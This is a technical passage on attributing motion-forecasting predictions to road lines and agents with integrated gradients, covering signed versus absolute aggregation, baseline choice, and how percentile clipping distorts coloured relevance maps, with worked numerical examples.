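In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) examined how often inputs make a forecast worse. They computed Shapley values for the surrounding agents in recorded scenes, using the negative log-likelihood of the true future as the score. A lower score is better, so helpful agents have negative values, the reverse of Lu and colleagues' convention. Jost and colleagues then reran the predictors with only the helpful agents, and with none.

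For QEANet, a predictor tested on the nuScenes driving data, the average error of the best of ten paths was 1.116 metres without other agents, 0.961 with only the helpful ones and 1.053 with all of them. The helpful agents reduced the error by 0.155 metres, and the harmful ones added back 0.092. For MTR on Waymo data, the harmful agents made little difference. The error was 0.893 metres without other agents, 0.695 with only the helpful ones and 0.700 with all of them.

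Some of the gap for QEANet comes from how the helpful agents were selected. Jost and colleagues chose them by looking at the true future, and leaving out agents that happened to push a forecast the wrong way will lower the error even if the pushes were random. Still, the result shows how much information an unsigned map can leave out. Using a different colour for each sign would solve this without extra computation.

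Because each vector has several features, one can sum their attributions before or after dropping the sign. Lu and colleagues sum first, and the reverse order can give a different result. Suppose a score depends on how far a border segment veers to the left, measured as the sideways coordinate of its end point minus that of its start point. The baseline is 0, and negative coordinates are to the right of the car.

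| Border segment | Start point | End point | Relevance of start | Relevance of end | Sum, then absolute value | Absolute values, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −3.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Bent to the left | −3.0 | −2.4 | 3.0 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Only the bent segment changes the score, and summing the relevances before taking absolute values shows this. Taking absolute values first makes the straight segment darker than the bent one, because the straight segment's end points have large, opposite relevances that reflect its position rather than its direction.

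So summing first is the better order, but it leaves the straight segment blank. The model does depend on that segment, because the score would have changed if it had bent. A pale vector may be one that the model ignores, or one whose feature attributions cancel out.

### Vectors, polylines and input types

Signed relevances can be summed further, over each polyline and then over the whole map, and the totals still satisfy completeness. Summing absolute values instead does not preserve completeness. For example, a border whose three vectors have relevances of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 has a signed total of 0.2, but the absolute values add up to 0.6.

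The number of vectors in a border affects how dark it looks on the relevance map, even when all their attributions have the same sign. Suppose a border raises the score by 0.20 and its vectors share this equally. With 10 vectors, each gets 0.02, and with 40, each gets 0.005. The border with 40 vectors looks paler, although the model relies on it just as much. In VectorNet the shares will rarely be equal, because max-pooling passes on only the largest values, but dividing a border into more vectors still makes it paler.

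Shading each vector by its own relevance makes roads look less important than histories. One second of motion at ten frames a second makes about ten vectors, while a map can have 2,000. If the history and the map each contribute 0.3 to the score, the average relevance is 0.03 for a history vector and 0.00015 for a map vector, so the car's own track would be 200 times as dark as the road.

Totals by input type remove this disadvantage but can introduce the opposite one. Suppose 100 map vectors have relevances of magnitude 0.01 and random sign. Their absolute values add up to 1.00, while their signed total will typically have a magnitude of about 0.1. Dropping the signs before adding can therefore give an input type with many vectors a large share made up of small fluctuations, while dropping them afterwards can hide strong effects of opposite sign. Lu and colleagues use the sum of integrated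 gradients to report what share of the relevance goes to the target's history, to other agents and to the map, but they do not state whether they dropped the signs before or after adding. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately, along with the number of vectors, would avoid the ambiguity.

Totals by feature need similar care because the same information can appear twice. In Lu and colleagues' data, a car's speed appears both in the length of its history vectors and in a velocity feature. Two models that both rely on speed would have very different feature totals if one got it from the coordinates and the other from the velocity feature.

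Averaging relevance over many scenes requires a way to combine the values for neighbouring cars, which differ from scene to scene and mostly do not matter. If one of ten neighbours has a relevance of 0.5 and the others have 0, the mean is only 0.05. Makansi and colleagues therefore take the largest value among the neighbours in each scene and average these maxima over the dataset. This keeps a single important neighbour from being averaged away, but it can hide negative relevance. If two neighbours have relevances of 0.1 and −0.6, the maximum is 0.1, although together they made the forecast worse.

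Motzkus and Bernhard use another rule, which they apply to internal features of a planning model rather than to road lines. For each feature, they average the absolute relevances over all samples and attach the sign of the ordinary average. A feature with relevances of 3.0 and −2.9 in two samples gets 2.95, although its ordinary average is 0.05. They use the result mainly to filter features. They then replace each remaining feature with its average value over the dataset and measure how much the output changes.

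### Edges and pixels as inputs

The procedure works for any input with respect to which the model's output has a gradient, so an analyst can also use it to explain a forecast in terms of relations between road users. Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo (2021), in *SCOUT*, built a predictor that treats a scene as a graph. Every road user is a node, and an edge links any two within 20 metres of each other. Each edge's weight is 1 divided by the distance. The researchers applied integrated gradients to these weights and drew more relevant edges thicker and in a different colour.

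The researchers show four scenes from German intersections. In one, the only edge with some influence links a truck to the car in front of it. In another, the strongest edge links a cyclist to a car behind that is about to turn right. Edges to parked cars also stand out, and the researchers believe that the model treats parked cars as the limits of the road. They did not test this, but it is plausible because SCOUT receives no map, and a row of parked cars may be its best clue to where the road ends.

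Carrasco and colleagues don't say which baseline they used or which score they explained. If the baseline weight was 0, nearness alone would raise relevance. A car 2 metres away has a weight of 0.5 and one 20 metres away has a weight of 0.05, so with equal slopes the nearer car gets ten times the relevance. Edge relevance also leaves out whatever the model learns from the two cars' coordinates, which enter the network separately. The researchers got similar pictures from the attention weights, but four scenes chosen as illustrations are weak evidence for either method.

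*Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) uses the relevances to help estimate a probability distribution over causal structures, which a robot uses for planning, rather than for visual inspection. The baseline is an input for which the model's output is about 0, so the relevances add up to roughly the model's output.

For models that drive from camera images, integrated gradients assign relevance to pixels instead of polylines. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) explains the actions of an agent that plays the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The analysis takes 20 steps from a blurred copy of the image to the real one and marks the pixels that make up the top 90 per cent of the relevance. When the agent was near opponents, these pixels lay on the lower parts of the other cars and their shadows. Lane markings stood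 out only occasionally. The analysis also propagates gradients back through time to show what earlier frames contributed to the current action.

XPeng's driving model receives four successive frames from seven cameras and plans a 72-point path for the next six seconds. *TuringPAI* compares two versions of the model, one of which compresses its image input, to test whether the compressed version still relies on the same things in the scene. That version reduces all four frames to about 30 per cent of the image tokens that a single frame normally produces, and passes only these to its language model. In a left turn by day, both versions had high relevance on the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, both had high relevance on the traffic signal and on a rear wheel or the tail lights of the car in front. The compressed version tended to have less relevance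 on sky, buildings and vegetation.

This comparison is by eye, over seven scenes, and XPeng does not state how the 72 points were reduced to a single score. The maps would show what moves the path in one direction if the score was the sum of the points, or what makes the path accurate if it was an error. They cover only the last of the four frames, so they omit any relevance on the earlier ones. XPeng's description of the two left turns also mentions no kerb or lane marking, although the planned path has to follow the road. One possible reason, as with finely divided borders, is that the road's relevance is split among so many pixels that each gets too little to stand out beside a tail light.

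## How does the baseline change the relevance of a road line?

Most of the examples so far used a baseline of zero, but we have not yet considered what zero means in a road scene. Every relevance measures a difference from the baseline, so the baseline should represent the absence of the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the model's score is near zero and which conveys a "complete absence of signal". For a network that recognises objects, a black image meets both conditions. For text, they use a vector of zeros, because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

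Road data have no value that represents missing information. VectorNet centres the scene on the target car, so an all-zero baseline puts every border and lane marking at one point under the car. A speed of zero means the car has stopped, which largely determines where it will be a second later. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example of the same problem. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, so it can hardly represent a missing measurement.

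The forecast has no neutral value either. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that classification tasks often have a well-defined "null" class, while regression, which predicts continuous quantities, has none. They list the baseline among the choices that can distort the size and direction of an explanation. If the explained score is how far ahead the car ends up, a score of zero is itself a forecast that the car stays where it is.

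### A road that grows out of a point

With an all-zero baseline, each number in the scene at the point α is α times its actual value. The table shows a car travelling at 8 metres per second in a 3.5-metre lane round a curve with a 40-metre radius, while another car crosses at a right angle.

| α | Lane width | Curve radius | Speed | Stored heading of the crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 m | 40 m | 8 m/s | 90° |
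| 0.5 | 1.75 m | 20 m | 4 m/s | 45° |
| 0.1 | 0.35 m | 4 m | 0.8 m/s | 9° |
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0° |

Halfway between the baseline and the real input, the lane is about as wide as an ordinary car. The sideways acceleration needed to follow the curve (speed squared divided by radius) has fallen from 1.6 to 0.8 metres per second squared. Shrinking a track does not change its direction, so the crossing car's past positions still run at a right angle to the target's path. But if the data store its heading as an angle, that heading is now 45 degrees, and the car appears to be sliding partly sideways.

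The lane is narrower than 2.5 metres for the first 71 per cent of the path, and few real lanes are that narrow. Sarpong and Commey note that training data do not constrain a network's gradients for such unusual inputs, but integrated gradients give them the same weight as gradients near the real scene. The shrinking does not change the angles between successive vectors of a border, so a network that used only angles would be less affected than one that used widths and distances.

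### Distance from the origin

When the baseline is zero, the factor x_i − x′_i is the coordinate itself. Suppose two border coordinates, one 5 metres ahead of the car and the other 50 metres ahead, both have an average gradient of 0.01 per metre along the path. Their relevances are 0.05 and 0.5, so the far point gets ten times the relevance even though the average gradients are equal. A real predictor may well be less sensitive to distant points, which would offset some of this difference.

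A lane marking straight ahead of the car has sideways coordinates of 0. If the baseline is also 0, those coordinates get no relevance, even if the model uses them to keep its forecast in the lane. Sturmfels and colleagues show the same effect in images. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no relevance, and a baseline of any other constant colour likewise gives no relevance to pixels of that colour.

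These results also depend on where the coordinates start. If we move the origin 50 metres back along the road and adjust the network so that its forecasts stay the same, the two border coordinates become 55 and 100 metres. Their relevances become 0.55 and 1.0, and the ratio between them drops from ten to less than two.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran this experiment on handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on pixel values from 0 to 1 and built a second one for the same images with values from −1 to 0. The second network had the same weights, with its first-layer biases changed to cancel the shift, so the two networks gave identical outputs and gradients. Integrated gradients still produced different maps with a baseline of zero, but the maps matched when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, which moves with the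 shift. This fix failed when the researchers added a checkered pattern instead of a constant, because a single lowest value cannot follow a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

Keeping the baseline at zero when the coordinates change is a mistake, because zero then represents a different position. Affine scale invariance preserves the relevances only if the baseline undergoes the same transformation as the features. An analyst can ensure this by defining the baseline as a place on the road and converting it into the network's coordinates.

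It also helps to check the preprocessing, which affects what a zero baseline represents. Higgs and colleagues standardised their network's inputs by subtracting the mean, which is common practice. In a predictor that does this, a zero in the input tensor represents the average coordinate in the training data. If borders lie equally often 3 metres to the left and 3 metres to the right, a border at the average position again runs through the car.

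### Noise instead of zeros

Lu and colleagues saw that a zero could be meaningful for coordinates, velocities and headings, and treated the two kinds of feature in a vector differently. In their VectorNet baseline, the line's type and identity number are zero, which stands for an invalid type and a line that does not exist. To each continuous feature they add Gaussian noise:

x′_i = x_i + ε_i

They tried standard deviations from 0 to 50 on an example and found that the model forecast much worse from this baseline than from the real scene or from all zeros, and in most cases worse than from noise alone. They wanted low accuracy because they thought a baseline should represent missing features and lead to the worst forecast.

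Since x_i − x′_i = −ε_i, the relevance of a coordinate is its average slope times the random draw ε_i, with the sign reversed. The coordinate's distance from the car no longer matters. About 8 per cent of zero-centred draws are smaller in magnitude than a tenth of the standard deviation, and about 5 per cent are larger than twice that deviation. Two coordinates with equal average slopes can therefore differ in relevance by a factor of 20, and a new draw would darken different lines on the relevance map.

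Averaging over 25 draws reduces the random scatter to a fifth. At 100 steps per draw, that takes 2,500 gradient computations for each target agent. Lu and colleagues describe sampling a noise term but do not mention averaging.

For the negative squared error of a linear model, the average relevance reflects only how much noise in an input would hurt the forecast. Unlike the relevance with a zero baseline, it is therefore never negative. In the previous section's model, with the forecast 0.8h + 0.2m and a true position of 1, a zero baseline gave the history a relevance of 1.12 and the map −0.28. With zero-centred noise of standard deviation σ, the average relevance of an input with weight w is w²σ², so for σ = 1 the history gets 0.64 and the map 0.04. The map's relevance is now positive, although the map made this forecast worse. If the explained score is the predicted position instead, every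 average is zero, because the noise moves the forecast equally in both directions.

The published formula also gives the noise a mean of x̄_i rather than zero. If x̄_i is the feature's average value, the baseline shifts by that amount on average, and the result again depends on the origin.

Independent noise also destroys the shape of the road. If each end of a 2-metre border vector moves sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the vector's direction typically changes by about 35 degrees. Successive vectors of the roundabout border described earlier differ by only 7.6 degrees. As the scene moves towards its real values, the typical error in direction stays larger than the real bend for the first 81 per cent of the path. Almost all the gradient information about the curve therefore comes from the last 19 per cent.

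### Low accuracy or absence of signal?

Lu and colleagues refer to the original advice that a baseline should score zero. That advice concerned probabilities, for which zero is the lowest value. For the negative squared error, zero is the score of a perfect forecast, and there is no lowest value. In the linear example, the noisy baseline's average score falls from −0.84 at σ = 1 to about −1,700 at σ = 50. The search for the worst accuracy therefore has no natural end, and the total relevance grows with the noise.

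A baseline can also produce a bad forecast because it contains misleading detail, rather than because it lacks information. Sundararajan and colleagues warn against baselines such as a slightly altered picture of a microscope that scores zero for "elephant", because the relevances can then include artefacts of the baseline. A mirror image of a roundabout would have the same problem. It could produce a bad forecast because the model uses the borders, and the relevances would describe how the real road differs from the mirrored one.

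The noisy baseline has this weakness to some degree, since a border displaced by 20 metres may run across the car's lane. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, report a comparable effect in images, where noise can introduce features that are not in the picture and integrated gradients then mark spurious areas. They found that averaging over several runs helps somewhat, but call it a heuristic fix that requires more computation. Lu and colleagues' choice does avoid treating a stopped car as a missing one, and because accuracy at the baseline is low, the relevances add up to a clear improvement. But they measure improvement over a corrupted scene rather than how much the forecast depends on the road being present.

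### Half a border

A zero baseline also causes problems for a line's type and identity number. Lu and colleagues write the type as a list with a single 1, for instance (0, 1, 0) for a road border. Halfway from the baseline this becomes (0, 0.5, 0), or half a border, which occurs in no training scene. The identity number of border 41 passes through 20, another line's number, after about 49 per cent of the path. The border's vectors stay linked even then, because the network keeps the links between vectors in a separate matrix. The relevance of the identity number also grows with its value, so for equal average slopes, line 100 gets ten times as much as line 10, although the numbering is arbitrary.

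Integrated gradients cannot use the yes/no mask that commonly distinguishes real lines from empty slots in the tensor, although the mask would represent absence more literally. For example, a border might raise the score from 0.1 to 0.3 when its mask switches from "no" to "yes". The score is flat on both sides of the switch, so its slope is 0 wherever it exists. The mask therefore gets a relevance of 0, and the total relevance omits the increase of 0.2.

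Replacing the mask with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 does not always help. In a common design that Makansi and colleagues describe, the network takes a weighted average over a target's neighbours. If there is only one neighbour, its weight cancels out, so the output is the same for every weight above 0 and the relevance is again 0.

### Real scenes as baselines

The expected gradients method avoids artificial baselines by drawing them from the training data. It picks a random training example and a random point on the straight line between that example and the input, multiplies the model's gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the example, and averages the result over many picks. Because no single value counts as "absent", no colour or position automatically gets zero relevance.

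Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines on an image classifier by removing the most relevant pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how far the score fell. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but they did not name a best choice. A blurred baseline also did well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result depends partly on how closely the removal method resembles the baseline.

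The main drawback of expected gradients is the amount of computation they need. With the same number of samples, their relevances add up less closely to the correct total than those from a single baseline. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) also describes the method as computationally demanding, and tries to keep its benefits by converting the sampling of baselines into weights along a path. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that expected gradients often overstate the importance of irrelevant background.

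A more basic difficulty with road maps is that their lines, unlike pixels in images, don't correspond by position from one scene to another. Line 41 may be a border in one scene and a stop line in the next. Subtracting one scene from another pairs their lines by their order in the file, so reordering the lines changes the relevances even if the network ignores the order. The number of lines also differs between scenes. In Lu and colleagues' data, the German roundabout has 113 lines and a Chinese motorway merge has 71, which leaves 42 of the roundabout's lines without a partner.

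Using scenes from the same location solves the pairing problem, because the scenes contain the same lines. But VectorNet rotates each scene to match the target's heading, and mixing copies of a map at different rotations shrinks it. Halfway between a map and a copy rotated by 90 degrees, every distance is 71 per cent of its real value. If the two target cars are heading in opposite directions, the map at the halfway point shrinks to a single point.

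### Other paths

Other methods keep the two ends of the path but change the route between them, which can divide the same total differently among the inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several such methods, nearly all of them designed for images.

Guided integrated gradients moves the inputs with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where the score changes erratically. With a zero baseline, this could put some points of a border in their proper places while others are still underneath the car. Other methods use a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples, to keep the path close to realistic data. This addresses the problem directly, but it requires a good generative model of road scenes and makes the relevances depend on two networks.

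Xu and colleagues start from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpen it. Blurring removes detail without creating new light or dark spots, and the method needs no separate baseline. A similar method for roads might smooth each border along its length and then gradually restore the bends. A border with fixed ends would start as a straight line and curve gradually into its real shape. But a closed line, such as the edge of a central island, would shrink to a point under repeated smoothing.

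Some methods keep the straight path but change how much each part of it counts. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the score is changing there. This gives less noisy maps for images, where the score often levels off early. In one of the paper's examples, the score rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. If a predictor behaved the same way with a zero baseline, the method would put most weight on scenes where the road is less than a fifth of its real size. The method also lacks completeness, although Walker and colleagues state otherwise. By their formula, a score that rises steadily by 0.5 yields relevances that add up to 0.25.

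*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the path and the division of credit as separate choices. At each small step along the path, the change in the score is divided among the inputs according to weights that add up to one. One existing method makes these weights proportional to the squared gradients, which removes the distance factor. The border coordinates at 5 and 50 metres would then get 0.275 each instead of 0.05 and 0.5. However, the result now depends on the choice of units. Expressing speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes its squared gradient 13 times smaller, which reduces its share of the credit. Changing the weights also doesn't make the scenes along the path any more realistic.

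### Removing or straightening a line

The most direct way to represent an absent line is to leave it out. Makansi and colleagues do this with road users by cutting the link between a neighbour and the target. They argue that replacing the neighbour's features with zeros, averages or random samples still gives the network some signal. They can't remove the target itself, so they compare its past with that of a stationary agent. A speed of zero is a sensible baseline here because they state what they are comparing.

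The same approach works for whole polylines if the predictor accepts maps with varying numbers of lines. For the German roundabout, leaving out each line in turn takes 113 extra runs of the model. This can miss lines that carry the same information, since removing either a border or a parallel lane marking may have little effect while the other is present. Shapley values, which Jost and colleagues estimate for surrounding agents from random orders, account for this overlap, but a hundred orders would take about 11,300 runs here. Both methods give one number per line and don't show which part of the line mattered.

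To study the bend itself, an analyst can use a baseline that differs from the real scene only in the bend. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) develops this idea for medical data. Its ideal baseline gives a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in the features that cause the prediction. All the relevance then falls on those features because the distance factor is zero for everything else, so this result is not evidence that the analyst chose the right features.

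For a road, the baseline could be the same scene with a straightened border. A curve with a 40-metre radius veers about 5 metres to the side over 20 metres. Halfway between the baseline and the actual scene, the border veers 2.5 metres, which corresponds to a radius of about 80 metres, so the intermediate borders are ordinary gentle bends. The analyst would also have to straighten the neighbouring lane markings to stop the lines from crossing. The total relevance is then the effect of the bend on the score. Two runs of the model would also give this total, but integrated gradients divide it among the vectors. Distance still favours the far end of the border, which is displaced by only 0.3 metres after 5 metres but by 5 metres after 20. If the average gradients are equal, the far point therefore gets 16 times the relevance of the near one.

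## What does percentile clipping do to the coloured map?

Once every vector has a relevance, the analyst still has to turn it into a colour. The obvious method is to divide each magnitude by the largest one in the scene, so that a vector with half the top relevance gets half the top shade. But if one or two vectors far exceed the rest, everything else comes out almost white. Lu and colleagues wanted to stop extreme values from dominating the colours in this way, so they normalised the shading with the 99th percentile. The usual rule is

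shade = min(|relevance| / q, 1)

Here q is the 99th percentile of the vectors' magnitudes. Shades run from 0 (blank) to 1 (the darkest colour). The roughly 1 per cent of vectors with magnitudes above q all get a shade of 1, however large those magnitudes are.

### A habit from image maps

The rule comes from work on photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average and can distort the colour scale. Their maps showed high values as bright, so without a cap a map could be almost entirely black. They found that capping values at the 99th percentile was sufficient.

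PAIR's *Saliency Library*, a collection of attribution code, includes a function that takes absolute values, merges the colour channels, clips at a chosen percentile and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A second function keeps the sign and returns values from −1 to 1. The practice continues in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), which scales each map of a brain scan to its 99th percentile.

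An image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size, has 89,401 pixels, so capping values at the 99th percentile removes the differences among the top 894. In a small road scene, the top 1 per cent may be only two vectors, and both may belong to the target's own history.

### An example with 200 vectors

Suppose a scene has 200 vectors. Two history vectors have relevances of 50 and 20, the strongest road vector has 2, and the other 197 have less. If we divide by the maximum, the strongest road vector gets a shade of 2/50 = 0.04, which is about ten levels from blank on a screen with 256 levels of brightness.

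To find the 99th percentile, software sorts the values and goes 99 per cent of the way from the smallest to the largest. Counting from 0, the last position is 199, and 0.99 × 199 = 197.01. The road vector is at position 197 and the weaker history vector at 198. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, interpolates linearly between the two by default:

q = 2 + 0.01 × (20 − 2) = 2.18

The road vector now has a shade of 2/2.18 = 0.92, and both history vectors have a shade of 1, so the drawing barely shows a 25-to-1 difference in relevance. It would be exactly the same if the largest value were 500 instead of 50.

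Relevances below q, however, keep their proportions, because the rule divides them all by the same number. A road vector with half the relevance of another is still shaded half as strongly. A clipped map can therefore show which parts of the road matter more than others, but to judge whether the road matters as much as the history, the reader needs the relevances themselves or their totals by input type.

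In this scene q falls in the wide gap between 2 and 20, so it depends heavily on the interpolation method. NumPy's other methods return values from 2 to 20. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, clips by share of the total relevance rather than by rank. By default, its image-drawing function gives the darkest colour to the highest values that together make up 2 per cent of the total. Here the first history vector alone exceeds that share, so q is 50 and the road vector stays at 0.04. Nain (2020) calls a similar setting "clip_above_percentile" in *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients*, a Keras tutorial. Set to 99, it also gives 50 here.

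| How q is chosen | q | Shade of history vector (50) | Shade of history vector (20) | Shade of road vector (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 50 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 99th percentile, lower neighbour | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99th percentile, linear interpolation | 2.18 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 99th percentile, midpoint | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 99th percentile, higher neighbour | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
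| Top 2 per cent of total relevance | 50 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

### Scene size and empty slots

If the scene has only 50 vectors but the same three strongest ones, the 99th percentile lies at position 0.99 × 49 = 48.51, between the two largest values, so q = 20 + 0.51 × 30 = 35.3. The road vector then gets a shade of 0.06, hardly more than without clipping. In any scene with 100 vectors or fewer, linear interpolation puts q between the two largest values, so only the largest is clipped.

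Large maps have the opposite problem: some road vectors get the darkest colour however small their relevances. With 20 vectors per polyline, as before, and ten history vectors for a lone target car, the German roundabout would have 2,270 vectors, of which 23 would lie above q (assuming no ties). Even if all ten history vectors were among them, the other 13 would be road vectors. Lu and colleagues used maps ranging from 71 polylines at a Chinese motorway merge to 163 at an American intersection. By the same calculation, at least 5 road vectors would get the darkest colour at the merge and at least 23 at the intersection. A model that made almost no use of the road in either place would still produce more of these dark road vectors at the intersection.

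Empty slots also shift q. Scenes differ in size, so software often pads them to a fixed length, and slots that the network ignores have a relevance of 0. Suppose the analyst counts 800 such slots along with the 200 real vectors. The 99th percentile then lies at position 0.99 × 999 = 989.01. The zeros fill the first 800 positions, so q lies at position 189.01 among the real vectors, which is roughly their 95th percentile. Ten real vectors now get the darkest colour instead of two, and the strongest road vector is one of the ten.

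Images can have the same problem. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, note that nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black and so get a relevance of 0 with a black baseline. The padded road scene has about the same proportion of zeros. The simplest remedy for padding is to remove the empty slots before computing q.

### Equal colours for unequal amounts

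When each map has its own q, the darkest colour stands for a different amount of relevance in each. If a road border adds 0.10 to the probability of an exit in a scene where q is 0.10, and another adds 0.01 in a scene where q is 0.01, the two borders look equally dark. A border can also become paler as its relevance grows. If its relevance rises from 0.02 to 0.04 while q rises from 0.02 to 0.08, its shade falls from 1 to 0.5.

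Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who invented integrated gradients, drew the gradients for a photograph at successive levels of brightness in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They noted that each picture showed how importance was distributed but not how large it was. In *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (Unofficial Google Data Science), they added that the last few pictures in such a series would look nearly black if they had not scaled each one separately. When Sundararajan and Taly gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, the total relevance fell towards zero, but the pictures did not show this because each was stretched to its own range.

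Using the same q for every map solves the problem. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) explains networks that detect damage in barley grains. It shows one explanation scaled in four ways: divided by its own maximum, by the maximum of a set of explanations, by its own 99th percentile, and by the 99th percentile of the set. It recommends the last, which makes colours comparable between maps and limits the influence of outliers. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also computes its lower and upper cut-offs over a set of maps.

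Lu and colleagues show six relevance maps from models that they trained and tested in various places, but they don't report q or say whether the maps share it. A border may therefore be dark in one map and pale in another because its relevance differs, or only because the rest of the scene does. *TuringPAI* compares maps from the compressed and uncompressed versions of XPeng's driving model. In one camera view, it reports that relevance around a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is more apparent in the compressed version's map, and suggests that this version may be using an additional cue. If the two maps have separate scales, the same relevance will look stronger in the map with the lower q.

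On a shared scale, a scene with small relevances may come out almost blank. Drawing it a second time with its own q can show where the relevance lies. Scenes can share a q only if their relevances come from comparable baselines and are in the same units, rather than some in metres and others in probabilities.

### Why clip at all?

The best argument for clipping is that maps without it can hide most of the relevance. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, set out four principles for drawing attributions:

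- Graphical integrity means that brightness is proportional to relevance, and that positive and negative values look different.
- Coverage means that a large fraction of the important features is visible.
- Morphological clarity means that the highlighted features have clear shapes rather than scattered specks.
- Layer separation means that the viewer can see both the relevance and the original image.

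The first two conflict when relevance is very uneven. In a photograph of a fireboat, dividing by the maximum left only about the top 500 pixels visible, which held 7.7 per cent of the total relevance. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, a viewer would have to see around 150,000 pixels to cover 80 per cent of the relevance.

For the fireboat, the researchers then took the strongest pixels that together made up 75 per cent of the positive relevance. The weakest of these had one twenty-fifth of the maximum relevance, so its brightness was about 10 out of 255, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile cut the ratio between the maximum and this pixel from 25 to 5, which raised the pixel's brightness to about 50 and made it visible. It also made the top 1 per cent of pixels all look alike.

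The 200-vector scene also starts with a ratio of 25, but clipping removes nearly all of that difference because the strongest history vector is 23 times q. The fireboat's maximum was only about five times q. Clipping at a percentile that mildly changes a photograph's map can therefore drastically change a road scene's map.

Still, the road scene shows why clipping can be useful. If one border consists of 20 vectors with a relevance of 1.5 each, it contributes 30 in total, more than the second history vector. Without clipping, each border vector has a shade of 0.03, and a reader would probably overlook the whole border. Clipping raises each shade to 0.69, which makes the border's contribution visible.

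### What did doctors prefer?

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues tested the trade-off with five ophthalmologists who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Two of them assessed each photograph, then saw two drawings of the same relevances side by side and chose the one that better supported their assessment. The first comparison used 87 images and paired an unclipped drawing with one that capped values at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero.

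The doctors preferred the unclipped drawing about two to one. They found that the unclipped drawing more often missed important features, which explained most of the cases where they chose the clipped one. They also found that the clipped drawing more often highlighted irrelevant features. The researchers concluded that their cut-offs had probably been too aggressive and suggested letting users adjust them with a slider.

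A second comparison, using 51 images, tested the clipped drawing against one that only outlined the most relevant regions. The doctors preferred the outlines, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed more features. In 31 of the 36 assessments where a doctor did not prefer the outline, missing features were among the reasons.

The study does not settle whether to clip a road map at the 99th percentile. Its cap was lower, although a road map that includes 80 per cent empty slots would have about the same cap. Its clipped drawings also left out weak values at the bottom of the range. The doctors judged how well a drawing supported their own assessment, not how well it reflected the network. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the retinal image that is not a sign of disease. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate certain makes of camera with certain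 diagnoses. A developer needs to see such a mark, even though it is clutter to a doctor.

Because drivers know that road borders and lane markings matter, an engineer may prefer the map with the darker border. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues warn that adjusting visualizations until they match the expert's view would encourage confirmation bias. This is a reason to set the clipping percentile for road maps before looking at the images.

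Cutting off weak values needs particular care because their combined relevance can be large. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets everything below the 80th percentile to the bottom of the scale and everything above the 99th to the top. In a scene with 200 vectors, the lower cutoff would leave 160 blank. If each of those had a relevance of 0.1, their total would be 16, eight times the relevance of the strongest road vector in the example.

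### What a figure should report

Readers can correct for much of the distortion if the caption gives q, the method used to compute it and the share of vectors clipped. For the example, the caption could state that q is 2.18, computed by linear interpolation over 200 real vectors, and that two history vectors exceed it, with relevances of 50 and 20. With so few vectors clipped, their values fit in the caption. The caption should also identify the explained score and the forecast it refers to, much as Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues recommend labelling an image map with the class and its score.

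Clipping can preserve the sign of each relevance. signxai, another attribution library, computes q from the absolute values, clips the signed relevances to the range from −q to q and divides them by q, so positive and negative relevances can still have different colours.

A colour bar should give relevances in the units of the score, with the top marked "2.18 or more" rather than "1". Captum leaves the colour bar off by default. Its code includes a warning that a map may mislead when the number it divides by is close to 0, because the darkest colour can then stand for a very small relevance. Maps used to compare scenes or models should all share the same q and colour bar.

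## What did relevance maps show when a predictor met unfamiliar roads?

Lu and colleagues presented their study of VectorNet in 2022 at IROS, a robotics conference. They used relevance maps to investigate why a predictor that forecasts well on familiar roads fails on others.

VectorNet is no longer current. According to *HiMAP* (2026), its vector format became the dominant way to represent a scene, but newer predictors such as QCNet encode agents and map lines in a way that stays stable as time passes and cars move. VectorNet's error rates are therefore a poor guide to how today's predictors perform, but diagnosing a model from a dark line on a relevance map works much the same way for any of them.

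### Six scenes and 36 tests

Lu and colleagues chose six scenes from the INTERACTION dataset and trained a separate VectorNet on each. The two Chinese scenes share one map but differ in where the vehicles drive.

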